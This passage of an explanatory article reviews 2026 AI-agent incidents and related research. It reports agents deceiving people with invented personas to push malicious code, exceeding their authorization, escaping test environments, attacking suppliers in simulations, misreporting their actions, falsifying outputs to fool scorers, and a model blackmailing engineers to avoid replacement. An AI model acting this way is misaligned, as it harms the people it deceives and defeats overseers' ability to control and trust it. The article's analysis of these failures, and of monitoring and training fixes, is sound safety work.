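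In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the rules. But AISI says this doesn't fully explain what happened, because in other runs an agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly and still went outside its assignment.

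AISI doesn't yet know how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people rather than characters in an exercise. The answer matters for judging an agent's aims, but less for judging the danger, because an agent that mistakes real people for characters can do them the same harm without intending to.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users what work it had done (Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests the model sometimes went beyond its assignment without asking, and it gave inaccurate accounts of its actions more often than its predecessor did.

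Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that one improvement in the model was that it was less "lazy" when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorized behaviour. Customers want an agent that keeps trying when its first approach fails, but such an agent has more chances to try something forbidden.

AISI had also tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulations that could not affect real systems. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model carried out an unsanctioned attack on software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of runs. The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, though GPT-5.5 faced a smaller set of tests. GPT-6 Astra sometimes carried out the attack even after AISI had told it that anything not listed was off limits. AISI ran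 these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognized a simulation.

OpenAI says the opposite in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, where it reports that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Both results could be correct, because the tests differ. But if a company and an outside evaluator disagree about whether a new model behaves better than the last one, it is hard to know whether engineering is solving the problem.

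### Loss of control or faulty tests

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". For several days its agents did things that no human had directed and that the people responsible for stopping them didn't know about, which is loss of control in the plain sense. AISI says the kind of deception it saw was largely theoretical until recently. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

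Good evidence also supports LeCun's view that the people running the agents were at fault. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes a similar view. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. The company estimates that the monitoring it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

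OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise computer systems in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. That is a large reduction, but a company that runs many agents could still see break-in attempts. Suppose one agent in 50 would attempt a break-in without those protections. A hundredfold drop leaves one in 5,000, so a company with 50,000 agents should still expect ten attempts. Even one attempt could lead to many more, since hundreds of agents at Hugging Face used a method that a single agent had discovered.

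A later incident suggests that the repairs had greatly improved detection since the summer but had not fixed containment. Mint reports that on September 20 another OpenAI research model, which was meant to work offline, reached a public chatbot during training. Monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

The two readings overlap. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the break-in, and that training then reinforced those attempts. An engineer can reasonably call this a fault in the training. It is also what Norbert Wiener warned about in 1960, a machine whose purpose only resembles the one its makers wanted.

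Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes a third interpretation, that the companies staged the incidents to show off their products. This is unlikely for the largest incident, because Hugging Face reported the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents. AISI, which has no model to sell, also had to admit that its monitoring was inadequate.

### Why the incidents don't give a probability of extinction

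Suppose that in 2025 a woman thought AI could cause human extinction only if agents broke their instructions in pursuit of a goal. She gave that a 50 per cent chance, and gave a 1 per cent chance that it would then lead to everyone's death, so she put the risk of extinction at 0.5 per cent. After the incidents of 2026 she is certain that agents break their instructions in this way, so her estimate doubles to 1 per cent. If she had already been 95 per cent sure, it would have risen only from 0.95 to 1 per cent.

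The incidents are much weaker evidence about the second step. The agents came nowhere near having the means to kill everyone, and a person using ordinary caution stopped the most serious attempt that AISI found. The incidents also don't affect Ng's calculation for the Senate as one might expect, because its first step was that a leading system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, and no agent in these cases had such a goal. Russell would answer that his argument doesn't depend on one.

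Calling the incidents engineering faults doesn't justify estimating the risk at zero either. A fix that works for today's agents may fail with agents that are better at finding weaknesses. Nobody can estimate a rate for ordinary use from AISI's 10 runs in 122, because AISI tested the models with safeguards off on a deliberately hard task.

### What would favour one reading over the other

Some results over the next few years would help to decide between the sceptics and the technical argument:

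| What to observe | Favours the sceptics | Favours the technical argument |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models on the same tests | They break the rules less often | They break the rules as often or more often |
| Tasks with a permitted solution | Agents use it | Agents still exceed their authority |
| Products with all safeguards on | Serious incidents stay absent or very rare | Incidents like those in the tests appear |
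| After a repair | Similar failures stop | Agents find new ways to do the same thing |
| Oversight | Agents accept correction | Agents hide their actions from people or resist shutdown |

AISI's figures for OpenAI's last three models are evidence for the technical argument in the first row, and OpenAI's own tests are evidence against it. METR's findings on the last row are partly reassuring. At least 20 per cent of the agents showed interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained some falsified output. But METR saw only small trials, and in the cases it examined the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. If later agents used the same methods to mislead their supervisors, that would be a much worse sign.

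A good test score would not be conclusive, because a model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers would also need to know why a model had misbehaved. METR's investigation did not cover how training produced the agents' conduct, though METR had urged companies in late July to have the causes of serious incidents investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

### Whether hostile AI in stories makes real AI worse

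Language models learn from text that includes film plots, novels and articles about machines that turn on people. If a model learns from these how an AI behaves, it might behave the same way when told that it is an AI. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

In tests in 2025, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail engineers at a fictional company to avoid being replaced. Anthropic later said it believed the "original source" of this behavior was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*.

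The company's researchers are more cautious. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they think the main problem was a gap in safety training, which had covered conversations but not tasks that involve using software tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on expectations about AI that it had most likely learned from science fiction. A related model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, as if it were playing a different character.

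The researchers then trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AI that behaves well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not written around blackmail. Because the researchers added good stories and did not remove hostile ones, the result does not show that hostile stories caused the blackmail. Training without stories also worked. A dataset that imitated the tests had cut misconduct from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent, and a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, made up of example conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas, did about as well.

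Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to testing the cause. They trained four fairly small language models from scratch, changing only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, including mentions of characters like HAL 9000. The remaining two received the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents, which showed AI behaving either badly or well. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the bad one. The added documents covered the situations in one set of questions but not those in the other:

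| Text about AI in training | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the text about AI reduced bad choices on both sets of questions, which is the best evidence so far that such text can make a model worse. But the filter also removed news, research and warnings about AI safety, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from fiction. If warnings contribute too, people who write about the danger of AI may be slightly increasing that danger.

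Adding more text about bad AI had a smaller effect, and none in unfamiliar situations. After the kind of further training companies use to make models helpful and safe, the model trained on the extra bad examples made bad choices less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that including examples of bad behaviour early in training may make that behaviour easier to train away.

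Random guessing would produce bad choices 50 per cent of the time, so the 45 per cent rate for ordinary text is not evidence of a consistent preference for bad choices. Picking an answer is also much simpler than working for days as an agent. The researchers trained each model only once because of the cost, and all four models were far less capable than the leading systems.

If the effect holds for larger models, fiction contributes to the danger as well as to the fear. The sociologist Robert Merton described a similar case in 1948, in which a false rumour that a bank is failing leads customers to withdraw their money until it fails. A belief that came from *The Terminator* would still lack good grounds, but the film would have helped to make it true. Adding good examples worked better than removing discussion of AI, so the remedy would not require banning the film. Students in Budapest had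 trouble imagining good futures with AI, and writers who described some might also improve AI systems.

However, stories don't explain the Hugging Face break-in well. OpenAI traces it to agents that had learned to cheat for higher scores, kept attempting impossible tasks and adopted one another's goals. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that good stories would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.
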